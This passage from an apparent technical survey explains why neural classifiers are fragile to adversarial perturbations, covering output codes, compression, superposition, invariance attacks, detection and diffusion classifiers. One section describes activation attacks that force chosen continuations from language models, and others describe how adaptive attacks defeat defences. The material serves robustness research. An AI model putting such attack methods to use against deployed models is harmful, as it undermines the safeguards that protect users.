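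Engineers add redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can still read it after a few bits flip. In 2019 Verma and Swami applied the idea to classifiers. Their best design gives each class a 16-bit codeword and picks the class whose codeword best matches the network's outputs (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, 2020). Any two codewords differ in eight places, so an attacker who flips whole bits must flip at least four to produce a tie. Verma and Swami also divided the bits among separate networks, which makes the outputs less correlated (*Beware the Black-Box*, 2020). They reported that a standard attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 29% of the time against their design, compared with 100% against an ordinary network.

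The protection mostly disappeared when attackers took the design into account. Zhang and colleagues wrote an attack that works on the raw value behind each bit, and it produced a chosen wrong label in 98.6% of attempts on CIFAR-10. Judging by the image-quality figures they report, the perturbations were about 20% larger than those that fooled an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, and 40% to 50% larger on handwritten digits and traffic signs. The codes therefore added some robustness, but much less than the original success rates suggested.

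*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains why Verma and Swami's original evaluation was misleading. They had reported nearly 40% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. The original attack failed because the code took logarithms in a numerically unstable way, which corrupted the gradients. The re-evaluation removed that step, changed the loss and restarted the attack several times for each wrong class. This reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

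A classifier computes all the bits of its codeword, including the redundant ones, from one image, so a single perturbation can affect many of them at once. Redundant bits in a radio transmission are different because noise affects them more or less independently.

*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports up to 17.4 percentage points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's method, though that lead means less now that their method has proved so fragile. Combining the 2019 design with adversarial training gained about 18 points over adversarial training alone. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) learns the codes from data instead of fixing them beforehand.

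### How much input control buys one bit of output

Language models offer a better test of output size, because an experimenter can make the output any length. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) treats a model as a classifier whose classes are all the possible continuations of a text. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each output token amounts to 15.6 bits. The model converts each input token into lists of numbers, called activations. The attacker changes the activations of the first few input tokens to try to force an exact continuation.

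The longest continuation the attacker could force grew in proportion to the number of tokens the attacker controlled. In a model with 70 million parameters, controlling one token's activations let the attacker dictate about 24 output tokens. If each token has 512 activations of 16 bits, the attacker controls 8,192 bits and determines about 375 bits of output, or roughly 22 input bits for each output bit. Across models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this ratio stayed between about 16 and 25. Replacing whole tokens gives the attacker fewer bits to control and is a much weaker attack, needing about eight input tokens for each output token. Per bit controlled, however, Fort estimated that it came within a factor of two of the activation attack.

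Fort reads the results as support for the view that adversarial examples come from a mismatch between large inputs and small outputs. If the same ratio of input bits to output bits held for images, an attacker would need to control only 53 to 83 bits to choose among ten classes, and a CIFAR-10 image contains 24,576. The models tested are small by 2026 standards, though, and nobody has shown that the ratio holds for images.

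Even if it does, the result is about a different quantity from robustness within a budget. The law relates the number of inputs an attacker controls to the number of outputs the attacker can dictate, much as Shamir and colleagues count pixels, and does not include the size of the perturbation. The two single-number classifiers at ±μ have identical input and output sizes, yet one tolerates a perturbation 28 times as large as the other does. A long output also protects only against an attacker who needs every token to be exact, and causing one wrong word somewhere in the reply is much easier.

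### Compression as a defence

Some researchers argue that compression can make a classifier more robust. Compression cannot raise the best possible robustness, because a classifier that sees all of x can also use any rule based on h(x). But training does not find the best possible rule. Without compression, a network may rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on clean data but that an attacker can reverse within the budget. Discarding those features could make the network more robust.

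The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced, is a general method for choosing what to discard. It looks for a summary T of the input X that makes

I(T; X) − γ · I(T; Y)

as small as possible. I(T; X) is the mutual information between the summary and the input, I(T; Y) is that between the summary and the label, and γ sets how much prediction matters relative to brevity.

Mutual information does not depend on distance, which is a serious limitation for studying robustness. Suppose one pixel equals +5 for one class and −5 for the other, while a second pixel equals +0.05 and −0.05. The sign of either pixel carries one bit about the input and one bit about the label, so both signs score equally under the bottleneck objective. But a classifier that uses the first pixel tolerates perturbations smaller than 5, while one that uses the second tolerates only those smaller than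 0.05.

*Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) deals with this by adding a penalty on sensitivity. The penalty is the Fisher information Φ of T, a partly random summary of the input. Φ measures how much, on average over inputs, the probabilities of different values of T change when the input moves slightly. Stretching or squeezing the input changes Φ but not mutual information.

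For a linear summary with random noise of variance 1, T = w·x + noise, the penalty is ‖w‖². In the example with classes at ±μ, to separate the classes by the same amount, a classifier that keeps the component along a random direction needs weights 28 times as large as one that uses the direction of μ. Its penalty is therefore 784 times as large, so the penalty strongly favours alignment with μ.

Pensia and colleagues also prove that robustness in this sense implies compression. For 784 independent standard normal inputs, their bound becomes

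I(X; T) ≤ (N/2) · log₂(1 + Φ/N)

If Φ is 1, for example, T can carry at most 0.72 bits about the whole image. A summary that barely reacts to any small change cannot contain much information about the input. This lemma shows that a heavily compressed summary can be very insensitive to small changes, whereas under the feature compression hypothesis, compression implies fragility.

The lemma doesn't show that compression produces robustness, since the sign of the small pixel is just as compressed as the sign of the large one. The penalty is also an average over infinitesimal changes, so it doesn't guarantee that any label stays the same under a perturbation of a given size. In experiments on artificial and real data, the method still produced more robust classifiers.

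### Redundant evidence

Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020) argue against discarding information. They say that once a network has enough evidence for a label, it discards the rest as redundant, which helps it generalise but lets an attacker concentrate on the few features it uses.

Their theorem for Gaussian signals shows how redundancy helps. Suppose the quantity of interest is one standard normal number, the classifier receives n copies of it, and D is the attacker's budget for the average squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. When D is at most n, the strongest attack leaves

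½ · log₂(n/D) bits

of information. With D equal to 0.5, half a bit survives if there is one copy, 1.5 bits if there are four and 2.5 bits if there are 16. The advantage depends on holding the total budget fixed. If the attacker may alter every copy by the same amount, D grows in proportion to n and the copies add nothing. An ℓ∞ budget works in this way.

A classifier can also benefit from redundancy while keeping only one number. Suppose 16 pixels all equal +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A classifier that uses a single pixel tolerates an ℓ2 perturbation of 1, while one that averages all 16 tolerates a perturbation of 4, even though both reduce the input to one number. Using only one pixel is the kind of neglect that Yi and colleagues describe, and the lost robustness again comes from misalignment, since a single pixel has an alignment of only 0.25.

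### Networks with a few dominant directions

Compression can also mean making the network smaller, by deleting neurons or replacing a large matrix of weights with a simpler one. A network is compressible in this sense if most of its weight is concentrated in a few neurons or directions. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this concentration creates a few very sensitive directions, which an attacker can use.

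In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs whose squared weights sum to 100, the squared singular values also sum to 100. The singular values are the layer's sensitivities in different directions. If all 100 are equal, each is 1. If only four are nonzero and they are equal, each is 5, and if only one is nonzero, it is 10. Concentrating the same total squared weight in fewer directions therefore lets a perturbation of fixed length move the layer's output up to ten times as far. For ℓ∞ attacks, the corresponding danger is a few neurons with very large total weights, consistent with the dual-norm rule.

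Barsbey and colleagues turn this into an upper bound on each layer's sensitivity:

largest singular value ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖

Here h is the width of the layer, k the number of dominant directions, ε the share of the total sensitivity outside them, β how far the weakest of the k falls below the strongest, and ‖W‖ the square root of the sum of squared weights. In the example with four directions, the bound is 25 and the true value is 5. A rising upper bound does not prove that sensitivity has risen, although the paper also derives lower bounds with similar implications. It then multiplies the layers' bounds, correcting for how well the sensitive directions of one layer line up with those of the next.

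Their experiments support the link. When they made networks more compressible, by several different methods, the networks became more vulnerable, even under adversarial training. Compressibility also contributed to universal perturbations, which fool a network on many different images. But they cite work by Feng and colleagues (2025) in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and only extreme sparsity reduced it, so the relationship may not be the same at every level of compression.

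The score along μ uses only one direction, so it is as compressible as a layer can be, yet it is the most robust classifier for its data. High sensitivity is also not enough to make a classifier fragile. Multiplying the score by ten makes it ten times as sensitive but also moves the classes ten times as far apart, so the tolerance stays at 10. Concentrating sensitivity in a few directions does harm when those directions respond more strongly to an attack than to the real difference between classes.

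The directions with the smallest singular values may also matter. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe images in words in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models through the Lens of Intermediate Spectral Subspaces*. They found that ordinary attacks tend to push a model's internal activations towards directions that its next layer almost erases, and that an attack designed to do this was stronger than six others. Of the three models tested, the one with the largest share of such directions was the most vulnerable. Three models are too few to establish the cause, but here the harm comes from losing the signal instead of amplifying the perturbation.

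### More features than dimensions

A network may also represent more features than it has dimensions. In a layer with 20 dimensions, at most 20 features can have mutually perpendicular directions. When most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap, because the features seldom interfere with each other on ordinary inputs. Researchers call this superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that it is a major cause of adversarial fragility, and perhaps the main one.

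An attacker can exploit the overlaps by activating many features slightly, so that their small effects on one target feature add up. Suppose 100 features have directions of length 1 spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps between any one feature and all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20, or 5. A perturbation of length 1 can therefore move the network's reading of that feature by up to √5, or about 2.2, before any correction for interference. If the features were perpendicular, it could move the reading by at most 1.

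Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them, a design from Elhage and colleagues (2022). Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, though there was a marked exception when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average without adversarial training as with it.

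The evidence from a full-sized image classifier is less direct, because nobody can yet set its level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last layer, clean images activated 126 dictionary features on average, and images altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. Images altered by a one-step attack activated only 128, so a higher count is not common to all adversarial images.

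The superposition results come closest to showing that too few dimensions can cause fragility, but the number of dimensions matters relative to the number of features the network has to keep. The small networks had to reconstruct all 100 features, whereas a digit classifier needs only enough information to tell ten classes apart. Even among the small networks, some with the same amount of superposition differed in robustness. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the overlaps explains the difference.

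### Which compression hurts

A simple bound shows what a compression map has to preserve. Let D be the smallest distance between the compressed versions of valid inputs from different classes. Let L be the map's greatest sensitivity, so that a perturbation of length ε moves the compressed numbers by at most Lε. A classifier that chooses the class of the nearest compressed example then tolerates every perturbation shorter than

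D / (2L)

D cannot exceed L times the real distance between the classes, so this guarantee is at most half that distance, which is the benchmark set by the minimum-distance classifier. The number of dimensions does not appear in the guarantee, but the norm used to measure the perturbation affects it through L.

Compression is harmful when it reduces D more than L. Random sums do this by discarding most of the difference between the classes, and a classifier that ignores redundant evidence does it too. Concentrated weights and overlapping features do harm by increasing L more than D. Compression is harmless if it discards only variation unrelated to the class, such as the thickness of a pen stroke, provided the remaining numbers stay far enough apart relative to their sensitivity. It can improve the classifier that training finds if it removes patterns an attacker can easily reverse, as Pensia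 and colleagues' penalty is meant to do.

Fragility would be inevitable only if accurate prediction forced D/L well below the real distance between the classes. The experiments on output size do not show that it does, and the classifier that keeps only the component along μ is a counterexample.

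## What an attacker can do with the information a classifier ignores

The attacks described so far change a classifier's prediction while the true class stays the same. In an invariance attack, the attacker instead changes what an image shows without changing the prediction. This is possible when many different images give the classifier the same scores.

A classifier that uses only ten random sums of the pixels is vulnerable to both attacks. In the earlier example, the valid 7 and the valid 1 are 20 apart, but only a component of that difference, of length 2.26, affects the sums. An attacker who starts from the 7 can add the rest of the difference, a change of length 19.87, without changing any of the ten sums. The resulting image is 2.26 from the 1, yet the classifier still calls it a 7. The same image is also an ordinary adversarial example for the 1, because a small change to the 1 produces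 it and the classifier mislabels it.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows that this holds for classifiers in general. If the change can be any size, both kinds of attack can reach the same image from different starting points.

### Swapping the ignored part of an image

Ordinary networks lose information layer by layer, which makes it hard to find out what they ignore. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network that discards nothing until the last step. Every layer is invertible, so the network turns N input numbers into N output numbers, and the image can be recovered exactly from those outputs. On ImageNet, 1,000 of the outputs are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to those of two standard networks, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

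The attack has three steps:

1. Run two images, A and B, through the network.
2. Combine A's scores with B's ignored numbers.
3. Run the network backwards to turn the combination into an image.

The new image has exactly A's scores, so the network gives it A's label with the same confidence, but it looks like B. This worked for almost any pair of images on MNIST and ImageNet. To check whether the invertible design was responsible, Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked ResNet-152, a standard non-invertible network. They adjusted one image until its scores approximately matched another's, and found the same failure.

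Some images must share scores, because 1,000 numbers cannot distinguish every possible photograph, but images from different classes need not. Suppose a digit classifier's ten scores are the distances from the image to the nearest valid 0, the nearest valid 1 and so on. Any image with the same scores as a valid 7 is at distance zero from the valid 7s, so it is also a valid 7. The swap therefore works because the scores of trained networks leave out much of the evidence about the class, not because there are too few scores.

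### Why the usual loss permits it

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the failure to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Let y be the label, z_s the scores and z_n the ignored numbers. Because the network is invertible, z_s and z_n together contain everything the image x reveals about the label. This information can be split in two ways:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

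The term I(y; z_n | z_s) is what the ignored numbers add for someone who already knows the scores.

Training with cross-entropy increases only I(y; z_s), the information that the scores z_s contain about the label y. Once the scores contain all 3.3 bits of a digit's label, this quantity can't increase further, and the ignored numbers z_n add no information about the label beyond what the scores contain. But z_n may contain the same 3.3 bits, for instance if the scores depend on one stroke of a digit and z_n records the others. On MNIST, a second classifier given only the ignored numbers was more accurate than the original.

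Jacobsen and colleagues propose a remedy, independence cross-entropy, which trains the network against such a second classifier. The second classifier learns to predict the label from z_n, while the network learns to make that prediction fail and to keep its own scores accurate. An extra term, added mainly for stability, pushes the ignored numbers towards independent normal distributions.

They prove that if z_n contains no information about the label, the scores stay fully informative when someone alters the images, under two conditions. The alteration must not add information about the label to z_n, and the scores must not become more informative to someone who also knows z_n. The theorem also needs a third condition, that the altered images show their class as clearly as the originals. Without it, an attacker could replace every image with noise, which would meet the first two conditions,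 but the scores would contain no information about the label. In practice, the guarantee also depends on the second classifier being strong enough to find any information about the label in z_n.

To test the new loss, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position revealed the digit, and removed it from the test images. The same invertible network misclassified 57.1% of the test images when trained with ordinary cross-entropy and 34.7% with the new loss. When the clue was a background texture, which they shuffled at test time, the new loss reduced the error rate from 73.7% to 60.0%. After training with the new loss, swapping the ignored numbers between digits changed the handwriting style but not the digit. The loss helps, but an error rate of 35% after the removal of a single pixel means the network still neglects most of what makes a digit recognisable. The tests did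 not include worst-case perturbations of limited size.

### When robustness requires a wrong answer

Making a classifier less sensitive can make it more vulnerable to invariance attacks. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that this happens because ℓp norms cannot follow the shape of the true class boundaries. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the conflict precisely.

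Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of x. If the perturbation budget is larger than ε*(x), some image x′ within the budget belongs to another class. A classifier that gives x′ the original label is wrong, but one that gives x′ its true label loses robust accuracy, because benchmarks score x′ against the original label.

For example, place the valid 7 at position 0 on a line and the valid 1 at position 20. Suppose that the true class and the classifier's answer both depend only on an image's position along the line. Erasing a little of this 7 is enough to make it a 1, so readers see a 7 up to position 6 and a 1 after that. This makes ε* equal to 6 for the 7 and 14 for the 1. The test set contains only the two end points, so all three classifiers below have a clean accuracy of 100%:

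| Answer changes from 7 to 1 at | Images that readers would call wrong | Robust accuracy, budget 5 | Budget 8 | Budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 6 | None | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Position 10 | Positions 6 to 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Position 13 | Positions 6 to 13 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A budget of 12 is more than half the distance between the classes, so no classifier can score 100%, because images between positions 8 and 12 would need both labels. With a budget of 8, a score of 100% is possible, but the only one of the three classifiers to achieve it is the minimum-distance classifier, the benchmark for ℓ2 robustness. It changes its answer at position 10 and mislabels every image between positions 6 and 10. The classifier that always agrees with readers scores 50%.

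The conflict would disappear if we could measure perturbations with a distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that finding one is as hard as classification itself. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every other image by nearest neighbour.

They also demonstrated the conflict on MNIST, using a network with a certified accuracy of 87% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test digits, the network's label is correct and a proof guarantees that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter it. They made new images within this budget, some by hand and some with a program that moved each digit towards a similar-looking one from another class, and asked people to label them. The network agreed with people on 63% of the program's images and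 12% of the handmade ones, and the latter is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the network will keep the original label even when people see a different digit.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the high certified accuracy to overly robust features, which are patterns that still predict a data set's labels under changes large enough to alter the true class. Most MNIST pixels, for example, are almost black or almost white, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes nearly any change smaller than 0.5. A classifier that rounds first will ignore a grey stroke of brightness 0.4, even if the stroke visibly turns a 1 into a 7. The standard test set has no digits with such strokes, so this mistake does not lower the classifier's test accuracy.

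This conflict affects every classifier, whether or not it compresses its input, but only at perturbation budgets large enough to change the true class. A change within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 hardly ever alters what a colour photograph shows, so the conflict does not explain why networks are fragile at that budget.

### Checking the label against the input

Yi and colleagues propose using the ignored information to detect attacks. A detector would find the valid input of the predicted class that is closest to the actual input and raise an alarm if the two are more than r apart. A radio receiver can test a decoded message in a similar way, by encoding it again and comparing the result with the signal it received.

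Suppose an attacker adds w to the input x and obtains the wrong label i. The check catches the attack whenever

‖w‖ < ‖c − x‖ − r for every valid input c of class i

The proof is that the altered input's distance from each such c is at least ‖c − x‖ − ‖w‖, which is more than r.

If the 7 and the 1 are 20 apart and r is 1, the check catches every attack on the 7 shorter than 19, although a perturbation of 1.26 can fool the classifier that uses ten random sums. No classifier that must always answer can guarantee a tolerance above 10 for both images. The check can exceed this limit because it can refuse to answer, just as an error-correcting code can detect about twice as many errors as it can correct. However, an attacker who only wants to trigger refusals needs to move the 7 by just over 1.

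The guarantee assumes a perfect method of finding the closest valid input, and developing such a method is most of the difficulty. Anyone who had one could find the closest valid input in each class and pick the class whose input is nearest, which is what a minimum-distance classifier does. Good generative models could approximate the method, but Xie and colleagues left their design to future work.

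Yi and colleagues tried the idea on speech, using ten sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities*. They recorded a text-to-speech program reading each sentence aloud, and altered the recordings slightly so that DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, transcribed all of them as "he travels the fastest who travels alone", with a few spelling errors. To check each transcript, they gave it to the same text-to-speech program and compared about a tenth of the resulting sound with the recording. They counted a correlation below 0.4 as an error.

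The check flagged all ten attacks, but it also flagged some clean recordings in which DeepSpeech had transcribed a few letters incorrectly. The paper's table of results is harder to interpret, because it lists correlations near zero between clean recordings and regenerated speech, while the plot shows high correlations for many clean recordings. The test was also unusually easy, since the same program produced both voices. With human speakers, the check would have to allow for differences in pitch, accent and speed.

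Two versions of the check were tested on MNIST against one-step attacks on a network with 99.1% clean accuracy. The first trains a separate network for each digit to predict a hidden 5% of the pixels from the rest, and flags the image if the prediction is poor. Across the four digits reported in detail, this version correctly identified 76% to 96% of attacked images and 79% to 99% of clean ones.

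The second version uses a separate generator for each digit. Each generator is a network that turns a code of 100 numbers into an image. The method searches for the code that best reproduces the input and raises an alarm if the match is poor. In a test with 90 clean and 90 attacked images per digit, it was right more than 95% of the time on both kinds of image for every digit, and it made no mistakes for six of the ten digits. The search had to penalise extreme codes, because otherwise a generator trained only on 9s could produce a fair copy of a 0. This kind of check needs a generator that reproduces images of its own class well and images of all other classes poorly.

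None of these attacks was designed to fool both the classifier and the check. Adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, have defeated many detection defences.

### Classifying by reconstruction

A generative classifier makes the comparison for every class instead of only for the predicted one. It estimates p(x | y), the probability of the image x within class y, and applies Bayes' rule:

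p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

An ordinary network learns p(y | x) directly and does not need to learn what images of each class look like. Joint energy-based models fall between ordinary networks and generative classifiers. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains that they use the same network scores to predict the label and to estimate how plausible the image is. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have reported better adversarial robustness from such joint training, almost always on images.

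Modelling the images does not guarantee much robustness, though. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a joint energy-based model had a robust accuracy of 8.2% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and that two other generative designs scored zero.

Their own classifier uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise. The classifier adds noise to the input and uses the model to predict that noise under each possible label, such as cat or dog. It chooses the label with the smallest average prediction error over many noise levels.

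Chen and colleagues prove that with a perfect diffusion model, this procedure favours the class whose known examples lie closest to the input, much like the minimum-distance rule. By their definition, a perfect model has also learned the test images and their labels. The classifier therefore already had the original of each attacked image, with its correct label, when it reached 100% robust accuracy in their tests.

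The model they actually trained did much worse under ℓ∞ attacks, so they added a cleaning step. Before classification, it changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to make the image more plausible, without assuming a class. Their results on 512 test images were:

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Warping attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
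| Cleaning, then an ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| Cleaning, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

The best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 70.90% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but only 2.93% under the warping attack, which shifts pixels instead of changing their colours. The diffusion method does not train on any particular attack, so its training doesn't favour one norm. An ordinary network does nearly as well under the ℓ∞ attack after the cleaning step, which suggests that most of the method's ℓ∞ robustness comes from that step.

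These figures depend on the strength of the attacks. Chen and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, but approximated the gradients through all five rounds of cleaning because they did not have enough memory to compute them exactly. With a single round, exact gradients lowered robust accuracy only from 69.92% to 69.53%. They had also shown that a stronger attack cut the robust accuracy of an earlier diffusion-based cleaning method from 71.29% to 44.53%. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several later studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences because it received misleading gradients. Projected gradient descent that averages over the defence's randomness was more effective.

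Recent work also uses diffusion models without Bayes' rule. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on the internal features of a fixed diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, their clean accuracy was 71% to 82%, and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 56%, lower than that of the best adversarially trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) instead uses diffusion models to improve adversarial training, which competitive RobustBench models rely on.

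Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks because they cover every possible attack within a given radius. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) first bounded how fast a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change as the image changes. The bound does not grow with the number of pixels, but it can never certify an ℓ2 radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius was 0.156. They then adapted the classifier to noisy images and applied randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, this version had a clean accuracy of 91.2% and certified accuracies of 82.2%, 70.7% and 54.5% at ℓ2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes of only about 2.3/255, so these results do not confirm the figures for 8/255. The classifier still has substantial proven ℓ2 robustness, even though it reduces 3,072 numbers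 to ten scores, as an ordinary network does.

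## Why accurate classifiers rely on weak features that an attacker can reverse

On some data, every classifier must trade accuracy against robustness, even if it doesn't compress its input. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for an artificial task in which the most accurate predictions depend on features that an attacker can reverse.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

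- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- The d weak features are independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 95%, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of the average is wrong only when noise shifts it by more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so averaging gives a clean accuracy of 99.87%.

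Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.06. If y is +1, subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have when y is −1. The strong feature stays close to +1 or −1, so its sign does not change.

| What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
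| The average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Both, combined for the best clean accuracy | 99.95% | 0.6% |

The last row is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on clean data. The conflict depends on the budget, because below about 0.0135 the average of the weak features beats the strong feature on both measures.

### Why no classifier can escape

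Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of 1 − δ, its robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η is at most

pδ / (1 − p)

To see why, consider an attacker who subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ alone.

1. Take the inputs in which x₁ is +1 but the weak features follow the distribution of class −1. A clean input like this has the label −1 and a misleading strong feature, which happens with probability (1 − p)/2. An attacked input like this has the label +1 and a correct strong feature, which happens with probability p/2.
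2. The classifier cannot tell the clean inputs from the attacked ones. Whenever it answers +1, it is wrong if the input is clean and right if the input is attacked. Its correct answers under attack are therefore p/(1 − p) times as frequent as its clean errors.
3. When x₁ is +1 and the weak features also follow class +1, the two probabilities swap. The ratio becomes (1 − p)/p, which is no larger because p is at least one half.
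4. The same holds when x₁ is −1. Adding up all the cases, robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate δ.

When p is 95%, the ratio is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves. The argument holds for any network, training method and amount of data.

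The training method determines whether a classifier favors accuracy or robustness. For a linear classifier and a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues show that ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero. A weight w on a weak feature adds ηw to the average score, but by the dual-norm rule the attack can subtract εw, so the weight does more harm than good once ε exceeds η. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell MNIST 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training did not.

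### Averaging as a compression

The average is a compression map, since it reduces 10,000 numbers to one. It loses no information about the label, because the odds of +1 against −1 depend on the weak features only through their sum.

The average is also perfectly aligned with the difference between the classes in these features. The class means are 6 apart in ℓ2 and 0.06 apart in ℓ∞. The decision boundary lies halfway between them in both norms, so no classifier that labels both means correctly from the weak features alone can tolerate larger perturbations of both. The fragility comes from how close the classes are in these features, and a classifier that kept all 10,000 numbers separate would have the same limit. The robust classifier compresses the input even further, to the sign of a single number.

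The conflict also depends on the norm. Against an ℓ2 attacker with a budget just above 1, the average of the weak features is more robust than the strong feature x₁. The attacker can flip the sign of x₁ on every input, which reduces that feature's robust accuracy to zero, but can move the average of the weak features by only about 0.01, which leaves it right 97.7% of the time.

### TRADES: setting the balance during training

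Zhang and colleagues based a training method called TRADES on their split between natural error and boundary error. In the model above, with an attack budget of 0.06, averaging the weak features gives a natural error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.74%, while using the strong feature alone gives a natural error of 5% and no boundary error.

In their own, simpler example of a conflict, inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and stripes of width ε belong alternately to the two classes. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and makes no natural errors, but an attacker with budget ε can push any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has 50% natural error and 50% robust error. The perturbation changes the true class, so the Bayes classifier would be perfectly robust under the error-region definition.

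Training cannot minimise the number of errors directly, because small changes to the weights usually leave the count the same and so give no gradient to follow. TRADES uses a surrogate loss φ instead, a smooth function that is large when its argument is negative. If f(x) is a score whose sign gives the predicted label, the method minimises

E [ φ(f(x) · y) + max over x′ within ε of x of φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ) ]

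The first term penalises wrong labels on clean images. The second penalises any perturbation that moves the score towards the other label. Unlike the loss in ordinary adversarial training, this second term does not use the true label.

The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Take the logistic loss φ(a) = log₂(1 + e^(−a)) and an image with a score of 2. With λ at 1, the second term is 3.07 if an attack lowers the score to −1, and 0.03 if the score does not move. With λ at 10, these values are 1.15 and 0.74, so resisting the attack reduces the loss much less. For the striped line, a very large λ leads to the Bayes classifier, and a very small λ leads to a classifier that always gives the same answer.

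Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on robust error based on these two terms. When an attack flips the sign of the score, f(x) · f(x′) is zero or negative and the second term is at least 1, so that term counts every boundary error at least once. They also prove that the bound is almost exact for some distributions, so no better bound of this form holds for all distributions. But the theorem does not show that the two terms must conflict on a given data set. If some classifier makes both terms small, the method does not prevent training from finding it.

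TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where the defences in an earlier review had reached at most about 47%. It also won a 2018 competition with around 2,000 entries.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Nobody knows in advance which features of a photograph are strong and which are weak. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) tested whether image datasets contain non-robust features.

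"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. In the artificial model, the scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the strong feature. An attack with a budget of 0.06 lowers the usefulness of the weak features' average to −0.95, but that of the strong feature only to 0.84.

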